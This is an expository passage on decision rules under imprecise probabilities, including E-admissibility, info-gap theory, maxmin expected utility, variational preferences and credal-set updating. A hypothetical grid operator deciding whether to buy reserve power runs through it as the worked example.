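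The grid agent could do the same if it could buy reserve for part of the region, with proportional payoffs. Covering 22% of the region would reduce its largest shortfall from 12 to 9.3. Tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to cover the whole region gives the same expected values, but on the night the region is either fully covered or not covered at all. The expected values don't reflect this difference, which is large when the agent can't reverse the loss.

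### Rules that can leave several acts standing

The rules so far nearly always select one act. Other rules only remove acts that the credal set gives the agent grounds to reject. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares three of these rules after discarding any dominated act.

*Interval dominance* is the most permissive of these rules. The agent rejects an act if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some other act. Shedding load has an upper expectation of 30 and buying reserve has a lower expectation of 44, so the agent rejects shedding load. It keeps the other two acts because their ranges overlap.

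However, two options' ranges can overlap even when one option is better at every probability in the set. Suppose the agent could sign a different reserve contract that pays 50 in calm weather and 22 in a storm. Its expected value runs from 47.2 down to 38.8, which overlaps with the original reserve's range of 56 to 44. But the original is better by at least 5.2 at every storm probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Interval dominance misses this because it compares the original's value at 0.4 with the new contract's value at 0.1, and the storm probability can't be both.

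*Maximality* compares acts at the same probability. The agent rejects an act *a* if some other act *b* has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, so that the lower expectation of *b* − *a* is above zero. This rules out the second contract but keeps both running without reserve and buying reserve, since each is better than the other at some probabilities in the range.

*E-admissibility* is stricter. The agent keeps an act only if it is best, or tied for best, among all available acts under at least one distribution in the set. Running without reserve passes because it is best at probabilities below 1/3, and buying reserve passes because it is best from 1/3 to 0.4.

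Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two acts, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a fourth act, relying on the grid's batteries, pays 70 in calm weather and −10 in a storm, for an expected value of 70 − 80*p*. Running without reserve beats it when *p* is below 0.357, and buying reserve beats it when *p* is above 0.25. Neither beats it over the whole range, so the batteries are maximal. But at every value of *p*, at least one of the two beats the batteries by 3.3 units or more, so the batteries are never best and are not E-admissible.

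An agent that can randomise has a more direct reason to reject the batteries. If it runs without reserve with probability 20% and buys reserve with probability 80%, its average payoff is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 60 = 72 in calm weather and 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 20 = −4 in a storm, which is better than the batteries in both states. No mixture can beat an E-admissible act in every state. Under the distribution that makes the act best, no option in the mixture has a higher expected value than the act, so their average can't be higher either. Once the agent counts all mixtures among its options, maximality and E-admissibility coincide again.

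Troffaes proves that every E-admissible act is maximal, since no other act has a higher expected value under the distribution where it is best, and that every maximal act survives interval dominance. Troffaes also proves that an act chosen by Γ-maximax, the optimist's rule, is always E-admissible, while an act chosen by the worst-case expected value rule is only guaranteed to be maximal. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and the worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way. A 20/80 mixture of two other bets pays an average of 2.4 either way, so at every probability at least one of those two bets has a higher expected value than the selected bet. Minimax regret has the same weakness when the grid agent has no probabilities. The agent would choose the batteries, whose largest regret is 50, over buying reserve, whose largest regret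 is 60.

The amount of computation required may affect which rule an agent uses. With 100 acts, interval dominance requires calculating 200 expectations, a lower and an upper one for each act, while maximality can require 9,900 comparisons, each of which may be a linear programme. E-admissibility requires 100 larger linear programmes. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a quick filter, since any act it removes would also fail the stricter tests.

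### When several acts remain

These rules may not eliminate any option. In *Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, Troffaes (2024) describes a company that can buy machinery, pay for overtime or do nothing. The profits from these options, in thousands of pounds, are 440, 420 and 370 if demand rises, and 260, 300 and 370 if it does not. The company believes that the probability of demand rising is between 0.5 and 0.8. Doing nothing has the highest expected profit if the probability is below about 0.58, overtime if it is between 0.58 and 0.67, and machinery if it is higher, so all three are E-admissible. The worst-case expected value rule selects doing nothing, Γ-maximax selects machinery, and minimax regret selects overtime.

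Manski accepts that an agent in this position can call its choice reasonable but not optimal. To claim that the choice is optimal, the agent would have to settle on one of several hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and he considers such a claim fragile. This fairly describes the company's position, but the company must still choose an action.

An agent with several E-admissible acts can use a second rule to choose among them. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who championed E-admissibility, proposed comparing worst cases only among those acts. The grid agent would then buy reserve, and it could never choose the batteries. This order makes sense because the first step uses everything the agent knows about the probabilities, and the worst-case comparison only decides among the acts that are left. It helps the company less, because the first step eliminates none of the company's options.

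The agent can also look for more evidence, using the list of surviving acts to decide what to look for. The grid agent needs to know whether the storm probability is above or below 1/3. Lowering the top of its range from 0.4 to 0.33 would answer this, but raising the bottom from 0.1 to 0.3 would not, even though it would shrink the range far more. The largest shortfall also limits what the information is worth. An agent that would otherwise run without reserve can gain at most 12 units from learning the exact storm probability before tomorrow's decision, so it should not pay more than that.

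If more evidence narrows the range from 0.1–0.4 to 0.1–0.3, then of the two E-admissible acts, only running without reserve remains. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, narrowing the credal set never brings back an act the agent had already rejected. The worst-case expected value rule can bring back a rejected act, since the same narrowing makes the agent switch from buying reserve to running without it.

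If the agent works for someone else, it can show that person the range of values for each remaining act and let them choose. How much weight to give a bad outcome is partly a value judgment, and a person who must live with the result may have a better claim to make it.

### How far an estimate can err

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for agents that have a best estimate but no defensible limits on its error. The agent sets a target *t* for its result and asks how wrong its estimate *p*₀ could be before an act misses the target. The robustness of act *a* is the largest *h* for which *E*ₚ(*a*) ≥ *t* for every *p* within *h* of *p*₀. The agent picks the act with the greatest robustness, a rule Ben-Haim calls robust satisficing.

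Suppose the grid agent estimates the storm probability at 0.1 and its target is an expected value of 35. Running without reserve meets the target as long as the storm probability is no higher than 0.386, so the estimate can be off by 0.286. Buying reserve meets it up to 0.625, which allows an error of 0.525. Shedding load is worth 30 and never meets it. The agent therefore buys reserve. With a target of 60, buying reserve fails even if the estimate is right, since its expected value is 56. Running without reserve meets the target up to 0.273, so the agent runs without reserve.

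The preference switches at a target of about 46.7. An agent with a higher target takes the riskier act here, because the safe one cannot meet that target. If the target is 30 or less, the agent can shed load and be sure of meeting it, whatever the storm probability.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. In *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, he argues that it is maximin under another name. To get the info-gap rule from maximin, the agent treats *h* as the payoff, counts it only if the target is met at the worst point within *h* of the estimate, and maximises it. He also complains that the theory's proponents present it as new and do not mention Wald.

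Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the method searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer. If the grid agent learned that the storm probability could be as high as 0.9, it would still run without reserve under an info-gap analysis with a target of 60. Under the worst-case expected value rule it would shed load, because the lower expectations would become −78, 24 and 30. Sniedovich argues that when uncertainty is severe the estimate is little more than a wild guess, so the agent can't learn much by searching around it.

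How much the estimate matters depends on the problem. In the grid example, every act whose value varies gets worse as storms become more likely, so moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.15 would change neither choice. But suppose one act meets its target only below a probability of 0.5 and another only above 0.2. With an estimate of 0.3, the first act tolerates an error of 0.2 and the second an error of 0.1. With an estimate of 0.4, the first tolerates only 0.1 and the second 0.2, so the choice switches from the first act to the second.

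One repair is to assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich reports that Jim Hall and Hamish Harvey added this assumption in 2009 when they applied info-gap theory to flood management. It would give the agent a reason to care most about small errors in the estimate. But Sniedovich considers it too weak to fix the method, and he points out that it conflicts with Ben-Haim's 2006 book, which says that the agent has no basis for judging likelihood.

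Ben-Haim's defence is that robustness answers a separate question from prediction. *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (Ben-Haim, 2018) examines how far an expert's knowledge could be wrong without changing the conclusion. In his example, the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts had plenty of evidence of unusual military preparations in Vietnam but believed that the North Vietnamese would not attack during the Tet holiday. Without that one belief, they would have read the same evidence as a warning. Their assessment was the most plausible one but also very fragile, and a robustness check might have revealed the fragility in advance.

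The example supports using info-gap analysis to find which assumption a plan depends on. It does not answer Sniedovich's point about distance, because knowing how much error in an estimate a plan can tolerate does not tell the agent how much error is likely. An agent with defensible limits on the probabilities can use them directly. The grid agent's lower expectations show that buying reserve is worth at least 35 across its whole range of probabilities, that running without reserve may be worth less than 35, and that no act guarantees 60.

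### Rules that start from data

An agent often chooses after seeing a sample, and it can then use regret to evaluate the whole procedure that turns data into an act. Manski proves that when there are two acts, the procedure's regret is the probability of picking the wrong act multiplied by the resulting loss.

Suppose the grid agent can observe ten more comparable days, with no gaps in the record, and will buy reserve if at least four are stormy. If the true storm probability is 0.4, it will see three or fewer stormy days 38% of the time and wrongly go without reserve. That mistake costs 12, so the regret is 0.38 × 12, or 4.6. If the true probability is 0.1, the agent will wrongly buy reserve only 1.3% of the time. That mistake costs 42, so the regret is about 0.5. No probability between 0.1 and 0.4 gives a regret above 4.6. A cutoff of three or five stormy days would raise the largest regret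 to nearly 8, and ignoring the data would leave it at 12.

A 38% chance of error is higher than standard hypothesis tests in medicine allow. These tests hold the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5% and the chance of wrongly rejecting one to between 10% and 20%, whatever is at stake. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov criticised this convention in 2016 for treating the two errors so differently without a reason and for ignoring how much harm each one does. An agent using minimax regret tolerates frequent errors only where they do little harm.

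The agent can also derive the credal set from data, in a way that limits how often the set misleads it. *Decision-theoretic properties of possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) proposed such a method, and *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, Prim and Williams, 2026) extended it. For each candidate value of the unknown quantity, the agent calculates how often that value would produce data that fit it no better than the observed data do. To measure fit, the agent divides the probability of the data under the candidate value by their probability under the best-fitting value.

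If one of the ten days is stormy, a storm probability of 0.1 fits perfectly and scores 1. A storm probability of 0.4 scores 0.059, which is the chance it gives to samples that fit it at least as poorly, namely those with zero, one, eight, nine or ten storms. The true value scores 0.05 or less in at most 5% of samples, and the same holds for every other threshold. The values that score above 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set. The credal set consists of every distribution that gives this set a probability of at least 95% and meets the corresponding condition at every other level. The agent picks the act with the smallest upper expected loss, which is the worst-case expected value rule applied to losses.

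Martin and colleagues compare this agent with a "quasi-oracle" that has partial information about the true value. They show that the data will rarely lead the agent to rate an act as relatively good when the quasi-oracle rates it as relatively poor. In large samples, the agent's assessments converge on those of an oracle that knows the truth, so the guarantee does not depend on permanently overstating every risk. By contrast, they argue that a Bayesian with a conventional prior can be overconfident and accept some bets that systematically lose money over repeated samples.

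This partly answers the problem of checking a range against experience, since the method has a known error rate even though no score can verify each range. But the error rate is an average over repeated samples, so a single unlucky sample can still mislead the agent. The proof also assumes that the agent has no prior information about the unknown value and that its statistical model is correct. The 300 blank days in the grid's log would violate the second assumption unless the model also described why those days were blank.

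## Arguments for and against planning for the worst case

The grid agent buys reserve under the worst-case expected value rule because reserve is worth at least 44 at every storm probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Other rules give different answers for the same range, so the agent needs a reason to prefer this one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such a reason by deriving the worst-case rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility.

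### The axioms behind the rule

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a version of Ellsberg's problem that uses two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while urn B holds an unknown mix of red and black. People usually prefer to bet on urn A, whichever colour they are betting on. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability for urn B, and therefore considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set.

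Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 axioms apply to an agent that can mix acts. To mix two acts half and half, the agent lets a fair coin decide which act's result it gets in every state. Four of the six axioms are ordinary. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never form a cycle. A small enough change to a mixture never reverses a strict preference. If one act does at least as well as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high overall. The agent also strictly prefers at least one act to another.

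The fifth axiom is *certainty-independence*. If the agent prefers one act to another, it must keep that preference when it mixes both acts, in the same proportion, with the same sure result. The usual independence axiom is stronger because it requires this for mixtures with any third act, and the worst-case rule violates it. Suppose the grid agent can get a contract that pays 100 in a storm and nothing in calm weather. Mixed half and half with the contract, running without reserve pays 60 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, so its lower expectation is 36. Buying reserve, mixed the same way, pays 30 in calm weather and 60 in a storm, so its lower expectation is 33. The agent preferred buying reserve before the mixing and now prefers running without it, because the contract offsets storm losses that only running without reserve has. A sure result can't hedge those losses because it pays the same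 in any weather.

The sixth axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, is also about hedging. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it must like any mixture of them at least as much as either act. In urn B, a coin toss between a bet on red and a bet on black wins with probability exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Under the usual independence axiom, the agent could not prefer the coin toss to the bets it combines.

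Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it has a utility function and a single closed, convex set of distributions, and always prefers the act whose lowest expected utility over that set is higher. The proof first derives the utility function from the agent's choices among sure results and lotteries with known odds. It then values each act at the utility of the sure result that the agent finds equally good. By certainty-independence, adding a constant to all of an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and doubling them doubles it. By uncertainty aversion, the value of a mixture is never below the average of the values mixed. Any way of valuing acts that has these properties, and never lowers an act's value when its utility rises in some state, is the minimum of a family of expected values. For the grid agent, the value of an act that yields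 utility *x* in calm weather and *y* in a storm is the smaller of 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*.

How much this supports the rule depends on the axiom of uncertainty aversion, which describes a taste for hedging. If we reverse the axiom, so that the agent never prefers a mixture of equally good acts to the acts themselves, the same proof leads to the optimist's rule, Γ-maximax. The set of distributions also comes from the agent's preferences, as Savage's probabilities did, and the axioms do not require it to fit the weather log. But Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, and the axioms then support Wald's minimax criterion.

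### What every rule gives up

The mathematician John Milnor listed attractive conditions for choosing without probabilities and checked the four classical rules against them, in a RAND memorandum titled *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) and a 1954 chapter with the same title. None of the rules met all the conditions, as Suppes (1955) reported in his review of *Decision Processes*, the book containing the chapter. Milnor also showed which subset of the conditions singles out each rule, and four of the conditions distinguish the rules from one another.

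| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes no ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every act in one state changes no ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adding a new act changes no ranking among the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mixture of equally good acts is at least as good as each of them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

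Maximin fails the second condition because a payment that doesn't depend on the agent's choice can change that choice. Suppose a relief fund promises the grid 50 units after any storm, whatever the agent does tonight. The worst payoffs become −50 for running without reserve, 60 for buying it and 30 for shedding load, so the agent switches from shedding load to buying reserve.

Minimax regret fails the third. Without probabilities, it selects buying reserve, with a largest regret of 60. Suppose the agent could also run without reserve and export its spare power, for a payoff of 200 in calm weather and −150 in a storm. The best calm-weather payoff rises from 120 to 200, which adds 80 to the regret of every other act in calm weather. The largest regrets become 130 for running without reserve, 140 for buying it, 170 for shedding load and 180 for exporting. The agent switches from buying reserve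 to running without it because of an option that it rejects. A defender of regret can say that forgoing a better option is a real loss. But whoever draws up the list of options can still change the agent's choice by adding one it will reject, and an option the agent has overlooked could change its choice among the ones it considered.

In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves that no new rule can avoid such trade-offs. His example, retold here with weather, has three acts and an agent who has no idea which state is more likely.

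| Act | Storm | Clear | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If "clear" and "cloudy" are treated as a single state called "calm", A gives 2 in a storm and 1 in calm, while B gives the reverse. An agent with no reason to think either state more likely should be indifferent between A and B. If splitting "calm" in two changes nothing, they still tie. B and C also tie, because swapping the storm and cloudy columns turns one into the other. So if adding acts doesn't change how existing acts rank, and ties are transitive, A ties with C, even though C is at least as good as A in every state and better when it is clear.

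The assumptions cannot all hold, and different rules violate different ones. Maximin ranks all three acts equally because each has a worst payoff of 1, so it does not prefer C to A. The *leximin* rule breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, but it then prefers B to A only because "calm" is split into two states. The standard complaint against Laplace's rule is that it is sensitive to how the agent lists the states, and Gustafsson concludes that this complaint also counts against every plausible rival.

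This difficulty arises under complete ignorance. An agent with a credal set doesn't treat storm and calm as interchangeable, and splitting a state doesn't change the agent's expected values. As long as every distribution in its set gives every state some probability, the agent will also prefer an act that does better in one state and no worse in the others. But the worst-case expected value rule still fails Milnor's second condition. If the relief payment were 100, the worst-case expected value would be 72 for running without reserve and 66 for buying it.

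### Acting as if the storm probability were 0.4

A Bayesian who put the storm probability at 0.4 would value the three acts at 32, 44 and 30 and buy reserve, as the worst-case agent does. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann first proved for games in 1928, explains why. If an opponent picks the distribution from the credal set and the agent can mix acts, the agent can guarantee itself the same expected value whether it commits before the opponent picks or responds afterwards. When the agent responds afterwards, its best expected value falls from 98 at a storm probability of 0.1 to 44 at 0.4, so the opponent picks 0.4, the least favourable distribution. The most the agent can guarantee by committing first is also 44, which it gets by buying reserve.

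The worst-case act is a best response to the least favourable distribution, because it is worth at least 44 under every distribution in the set and no act is worth more than 44 under the least favourable one. This argument works only if the agent can randomise between acts. If urn B could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning, while tossing a coin to choose the colour guarantees a one-half chance. Even with randomisation, the two agents agree only in part, because a Bayesian who thinks the two colours equally likely finds both bets and the coin toss equally good, while the worst-case agent strictly prefers the coin toss.

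Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a more general result about statistical procedures, the *complete class theorem*. Under weak conditions, for any procedure, some procedure that minimises expected loss under a prior distribution does at least as well whatever the truth is.

With two states, a graph shows the reason. Each act is a point, with its calm payoff on the horizontal axis and its storm payoff on the vertical axis. Mixtures fill in the area between the points, and the acts and mixtures that nothing dominates lie on its upper-right edge. That edge goes from running without reserve, at (120, −100), through buying reserve, at (60, 20), to shedding load, at (30, 30). A straight line can touch any point on the edge without crossing into the area, and the line's slope corresponds to a storm probability at which that point has the highest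 expected value. The slope of the edge's first segment corresponds to a storm probability of 1/3 and that of the second to 3/4, which are the thresholds at which an expected-value maximiser changes its act.

Bayesians can fairly conclude that, for a single decision, they could reach any sensible act that worst-case planning offers by starting from some prior. But the theorem does not supply that prior. The worst-case agent gets its 0.4 from the payoffs, and different payoffs would give a different number. When it buys a bet on a storm, for example, it acts as if the probability were 0.1. Bayesians find this suspicious, since the chance of a storm does not depend on what the agent has at stake. The agent's defenders can answer that it believes only that the probability lies in the range, and that 0.4 is not its belief but the point in that range least favorable to its chosen act.

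### Pessimism is not risk aversion

Economists call people *risk-averse* if they would take a sure 45 dollars over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The usual explanation is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which applies even when the probabilities are known exactly. Pessimism about probabilities is separate. The bets on Gilboa and Schmeidler's urns have only two prizes, so anyone who assigns each bet a single probability of winning prefers the likelier one, however little they value the second fifty dollars. Risk aversion therefore can't explain why people avoid urn B.

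More evidence can distinguish pessimism about unknown probabilities from aversion to large losses. If a worst-case agent learns that the storm probability is exactly 0.25, it no longer has a range of probabilities to be pessimistic about. It runs without reserve, because that has an expected value of 65, compared with 50 for buying reserve. A second agent, which treats the table's figures as money and counts every unit lost as three, values running without reserve at only 0.75 × 120 − 0.25 × 300, or 15, so it still buys reserve. A designer who wants caution about large losses should put it in the utilities or in a separate limit on tail risk, because worst-case reasoning about probabilities has less effect as data arrive. A designer who does both should check that the agent isn't counting the same risk twice.

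### The traveller who stays at home

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst result of staying is a poor job and the worst result of going is death, so someone following maximin would stay, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi says that by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

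This objection seems decisive against maximin without probabilities as a general rule. Harsanyi was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice for people who do not know what place in society they will have. Rawls limited maximin to cases where the probabilities are unavailable, the safe option is good enough, and the alternatives include results that one could hardly accept. The traveller's case fails at least the first two conditions, because airlines have long safety records and the New York job is bad.

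The worst-case expected value rule uses those records. Give the Chicago job a utility of 100, the New York job 30 and death −10 million, and suppose the records put the chance of a crash between one in 20 million and one in 5 million. The lowest expected utility of flying is then about 98, which is more than the 30 from staying, so the traveller goes. Staying becomes the better choice only if the traveller can't rule out a crash chance above about one in 143,000.

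Harsanyi's objection is stronger when records are short. If the only plane were a new type that had flown 1,000 times without a crash, the usual 95% confidence limit on the chance of a crash would be about 0.3%, and the traveller wouldn't fly. If flights without a crash were the only evidence, it would take about 428,000 of them to lower the limit to one in 143,000. Refusing to board an almost untested plane isn't absurd, but the same caution would block many new activities that are in fact safe, and an agent that never tries them can't learn that they are safe.

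### Far-fetched disasters

For events that have never happened, an agent may have only its imagination to set a limit with. Suppose the grid agent thinks of a hidden fault in the reserve generators' controls that would wreck the network, a loss of a million units, and can't rule out a chance of one in 10,000. That possibility reduces the lower expectation of buying reserve by 100, to −56, so the agent runs without reserve. Then it thinks of a similar fault that might strike when there is no reserve, and it sheds load. When it thinks of one that shedding load might trigger, it goes back to buying reserve. Each switch depends on which disaster the agent happened to think of last. If the agent never scrutinises one option, such as doing nothing, in the same way, it will choose that option every time.

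Maximizing expected value has a version of this problem, since a Bayesian who gives the fault a probability of one in 10,000 also subtracts 100. But the worst-case agent bases its subtraction on the highest probability it can't rule out, which for a strange event can be thousands of times higher than the Bayesian's estimate.

The most direct reply is to use evidence to decide what enters the set. The agent can require a record of similar events or a physical account of how the disaster would happen, and apply the same standard to every act, including doing nothing. This would stop the circling. It won't always bring the limits low enough, because 10,000 comparable days without a fault still allow a chance of about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, which amounts to 300 units here. The agent then needs expert judgement as well as data, because it has to rely on engineers' arguments that the fault is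 impossible or much rarer than that.

### Giving implausible models less weight

In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed *variational preferences*, which replace the sharp boundary of a credal set with a gradual penalty on less plausible distributions. The agent values an act *a* at the minimum of *E*ₚ(*a*) + *c*(*p*) over all distributions *p*, where the penalty *c*(*p*) is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The worst-case expected value rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

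Suppose the grid agent finds storm probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2 fully plausible, adds a penalty for each percentage point above 0.2, up to 0.4, and excludes all other probabilities. With a penalty of 0.5 per point, running without reserve is worth 42 and buying reserve is worth 52, so the agent buys reserve. With a penalty of 1.5 per point, running without reserve is worth 62 and buying reserve is still worth 52, so it runs without. If all the payoffs were ten times as large and the penalty stayed at 1.5, it would buy reserve again. Variational preferences allow this because they weaken certainty-independence, so mixing acts with the same sure result, which lowers the stakes, can change their ranking. Such an agent grows more cautious as the stakes rise, which many designers would want.

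Whether this helps with far-fetched disasters depends on the penalty. In Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's widely used version, the penalty is a constant times the *relative entropy*, which measures how far a distribution departs from the agent's best guess. Suppose the best guess gives the hidden fault a chance of one in a billion, and the constant is 1,000. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 adds a penalty of about 1 unit but lowers the expected value by 100, so the minimum still includes the disaster. A penalty keeps the agent from planning around a disaster only if it outweighs the loss in expected value, so someone has to set it with the possible losses in mind.

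The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, gives each distribution a weight instead. The agent calculates an act's expected value under each distribution, applies a function φ whose curve gives low values extra importance, and takes the weighted average of the results. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. As φ curves more sharply, the agent's choices approach those of a worst-case planner. If storm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 get equal weight and φ(*x*) = log *x*, running without reserve is as good as a guaranteed 56 and buying reserve is as good as a guaranteed 49.6, so the agent runs without reserve. With the sharper curve φ(*x*) = −1/*x*, the figures are 48.2 and 49.3, so the agent buys reserve.

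In this model, a far-fetched distribution with a tiny weight has little effect unless the curve bends very sharply. But the agent needs weights over distributions, and it turned to a credal set because it had no evidence for choosing them. The designer must also choose a degree of caution, which can't be checked against weather records.

### Ruling out less

Another response to Harsanyi keeps the set of probabilities but replaces the worst-case rule with maximality. The traveller facing the untested plane may then go or stay, because flying is better if the plane is as safe as most and worse if it isn't. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that applies sets of probabilities to climate decisions, Bradley argues that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options, and that trying to find the best act on weak evidence can lead to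 poor choices.

The worst-case rule, by contrast, ranks every pair of acts, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's first axiom requires. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a complete ranking can be a mistake, because an agent with thin evidence would not be giving that evidence its due. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* goes further and rejects the assumption that every act is either permissible or not. If an act is permissible under some distributions in the set and impermissible under others, it is indeterminate whether the agent may choose it. Running without reserve would be such an act, since it is best over only part of the grid agent's range.

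Under maximality, far-fetched disasters cause the opposite problem. If each of the grid agent's three acts might trigger its own hidden fault, none is better than another under every distribution. Maximality then permits all three, even shedding load, which the agent could reject before it considered the faults. A person with good judgement may be content with that much freedom. But a rule that permits almost anything gives designers little assurance about what an agent will do, and they still have to specify how it chooses among the permitted acts.

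### One probability and how steady it is

Some Bayesians think planning for the worst case is unnecessary. They would have the agent state a single probability and how stable it expects that probability to be as it learns more, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms called *resilience*. A probability of one half for heads is very resilient after 10,000 tosses of a coin, but barely resilient for a coin the agent has never seen. The agent uses the probability to choose an action and its resilience to decide whether to gather more information.

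This approach lets an agent calculate the expected value of information, which a range alone doesn't. Suppose the grid agent spreads equal weight over storm probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. Its overall probability of a storm is then 0.25, so it plans to run without reserve. Learning the true probability would change that plan only if the probability were above 1/3. The agent considers this 22% likely, and changing the plan would then gain it 6 units on average. The information is therefore worth about 1.3 units, whereas the range alone gave only an upper limit of 12.

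However, resilience doesn't affect the choice between acts. An agent that gives each colour in urn B a probability of one half, however unsteady, values a bet on urn B exactly as much as a bet on urn A. Defenders of a single probability accept this and say that unreliable evidence is a reason to investigate, not a reason to avoid a bet. Their case is strongest when there is time to investigate and a mistake is easy to undo. If the grid agent has to commit tonight, knowing that its 0.25 is unsteady doesn't help it, and it runs without reserve because of weights that nothing in the log supports. Defenders can point out that the worst-case agent also acts on a number, 0.4, that has no special support in the log. But we can tell from the log that 0.4 is possible, and an agent that prepares for it knows the minimum average value of its choice if the range is right. In exchange, it gives up some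 value when storms are rare, 42 units a night at a probability of 0.1.

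## Learning from evidence without reversing earlier plans

The grid agent's range for the chance of a storm, 0.1 to 0.4, describes what it knows before new evidence comes in. The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in it. Bayes' rule replaces the probability of a hypothesis with its probability given the evidence, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the evidence. The agent drops any distribution that gave the evidence zero probability, and the updated versions of the rest form its new credal set.

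Suppose air pressure drops sharply on the evening before 80% of storms and before 20% of calm days. If the pressure drops tonight, a storm probability of 0.1 rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, and one of 0.4 rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73. Over this new range, the worst-case expected value rule still selects buying reserve, which scores 30.9 against 30 for shedding load. If the pressure holds steady, the range falls to between 0.03 and 0.14, and the agent runs without reserve. Before the barometer is read, this plan has a worst-case expected value of 63.2, compared with 44 for buying reserve whatever the pressure, so using the reading substantially improves the worst case.

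The drop in pressure increased the width of the range from 0.30 to 0.42, but further evidence of the same kind would narrow it. After three independent signs of a storm, each as strong as the drop in pressure, the range would run from 0.88 to 0.98.

### Why total ignorance never ends

An agent whose starting set includes every storm probability from 0 to 1 learns nothing from those three signs. Each sign is four times as likely before a storm as before a calm day, so by Bayes' rule the three together multiply the odds of a storm by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Starting odds of 1 to 6,336 become 1 to 99, which is still a probability of only 1%. Because the set includes every starting probability, some member of it leads to any given final probability, and the range remains 0 to 1. The same thing happens with any evidence that falls short of proof.

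The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem *belief inertia* and traces it to at least Isaac Levi's work in 1980. Peter Walley was not troubled by it, because he thought a trivial model suited a trivial state of knowledge. He also pointed out that starting points close to total ignorance can still lead to useful conclusions. Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal would change the update rule so that the agent also drops distributions that made the evidence extremely unlikely, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

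Walley's 1996 *imprecise Dirichlet model* lets an agent start close to ignorance and still learn. It applies to repeated trials of the same kind, such as test runs of a machine that either works or fails. Each distribution in the set corresponds to having already seen a fixed number *s* of imaginary trials, and the distributions differ only in the share of those trials that failed. After *n* failures in *N* real trials, the probability that the next trial fails lies between *n*/(*N* + *s*) and (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

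Before any trials, this range is 0 to 1. After 1,000 trials with no failures, and with *s* = 2, it is 0 to 2/1002, or about 0.2%. A single failure in those trials would make it 1/1002 to 3/1002. The agent can learn because the model excludes starting distributions that evidence would barely change. A set representing total ignorance would include a distribution equivalent to having already seen a million failures, which would still put the chance of failure at 99.9% after 1,000 trials with no failures.

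The agent therefore knows nothing about the next trial at first, but it assumes that the trials are alike and that no starting opinion outweighs *s* observations. Walley suggested setting *s* to 1 or 2, and no data can show which is right. The choice matters less as trials accumulate, but it can still change a decision. Harsanyi's traveller would board the new type of plane after about 286,000 flights without a crash if *s* = 2, but after half as many if *s* = 1.

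### A message that makes the agent know less

Evidence can also leave an agent knowing less than before. Suppose someone tosses two coins independently. Coin X is fair, and coin Y has an unknown chance *q* of landing heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if X lands heads, and it can exchange the bet for a sure 0.4. X is fair, so the bet is worth exactly 0.5 and the agent keeps it.

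Suppose someone truthfully tells the agent whether the two coins match. They match with probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is one half whatever the bias of Y. The probability that both land heads is ½*q*, so if they match, the probability that X landed heads is ½*q* divided by ½, or *q*. If they differ, it is 1 − *q*. Since *q* could be anything, the agent's probability for heads on X widens from one half to the whole range between 0 and 1 whichever message it hears, an effect statisticians call *dilation*.

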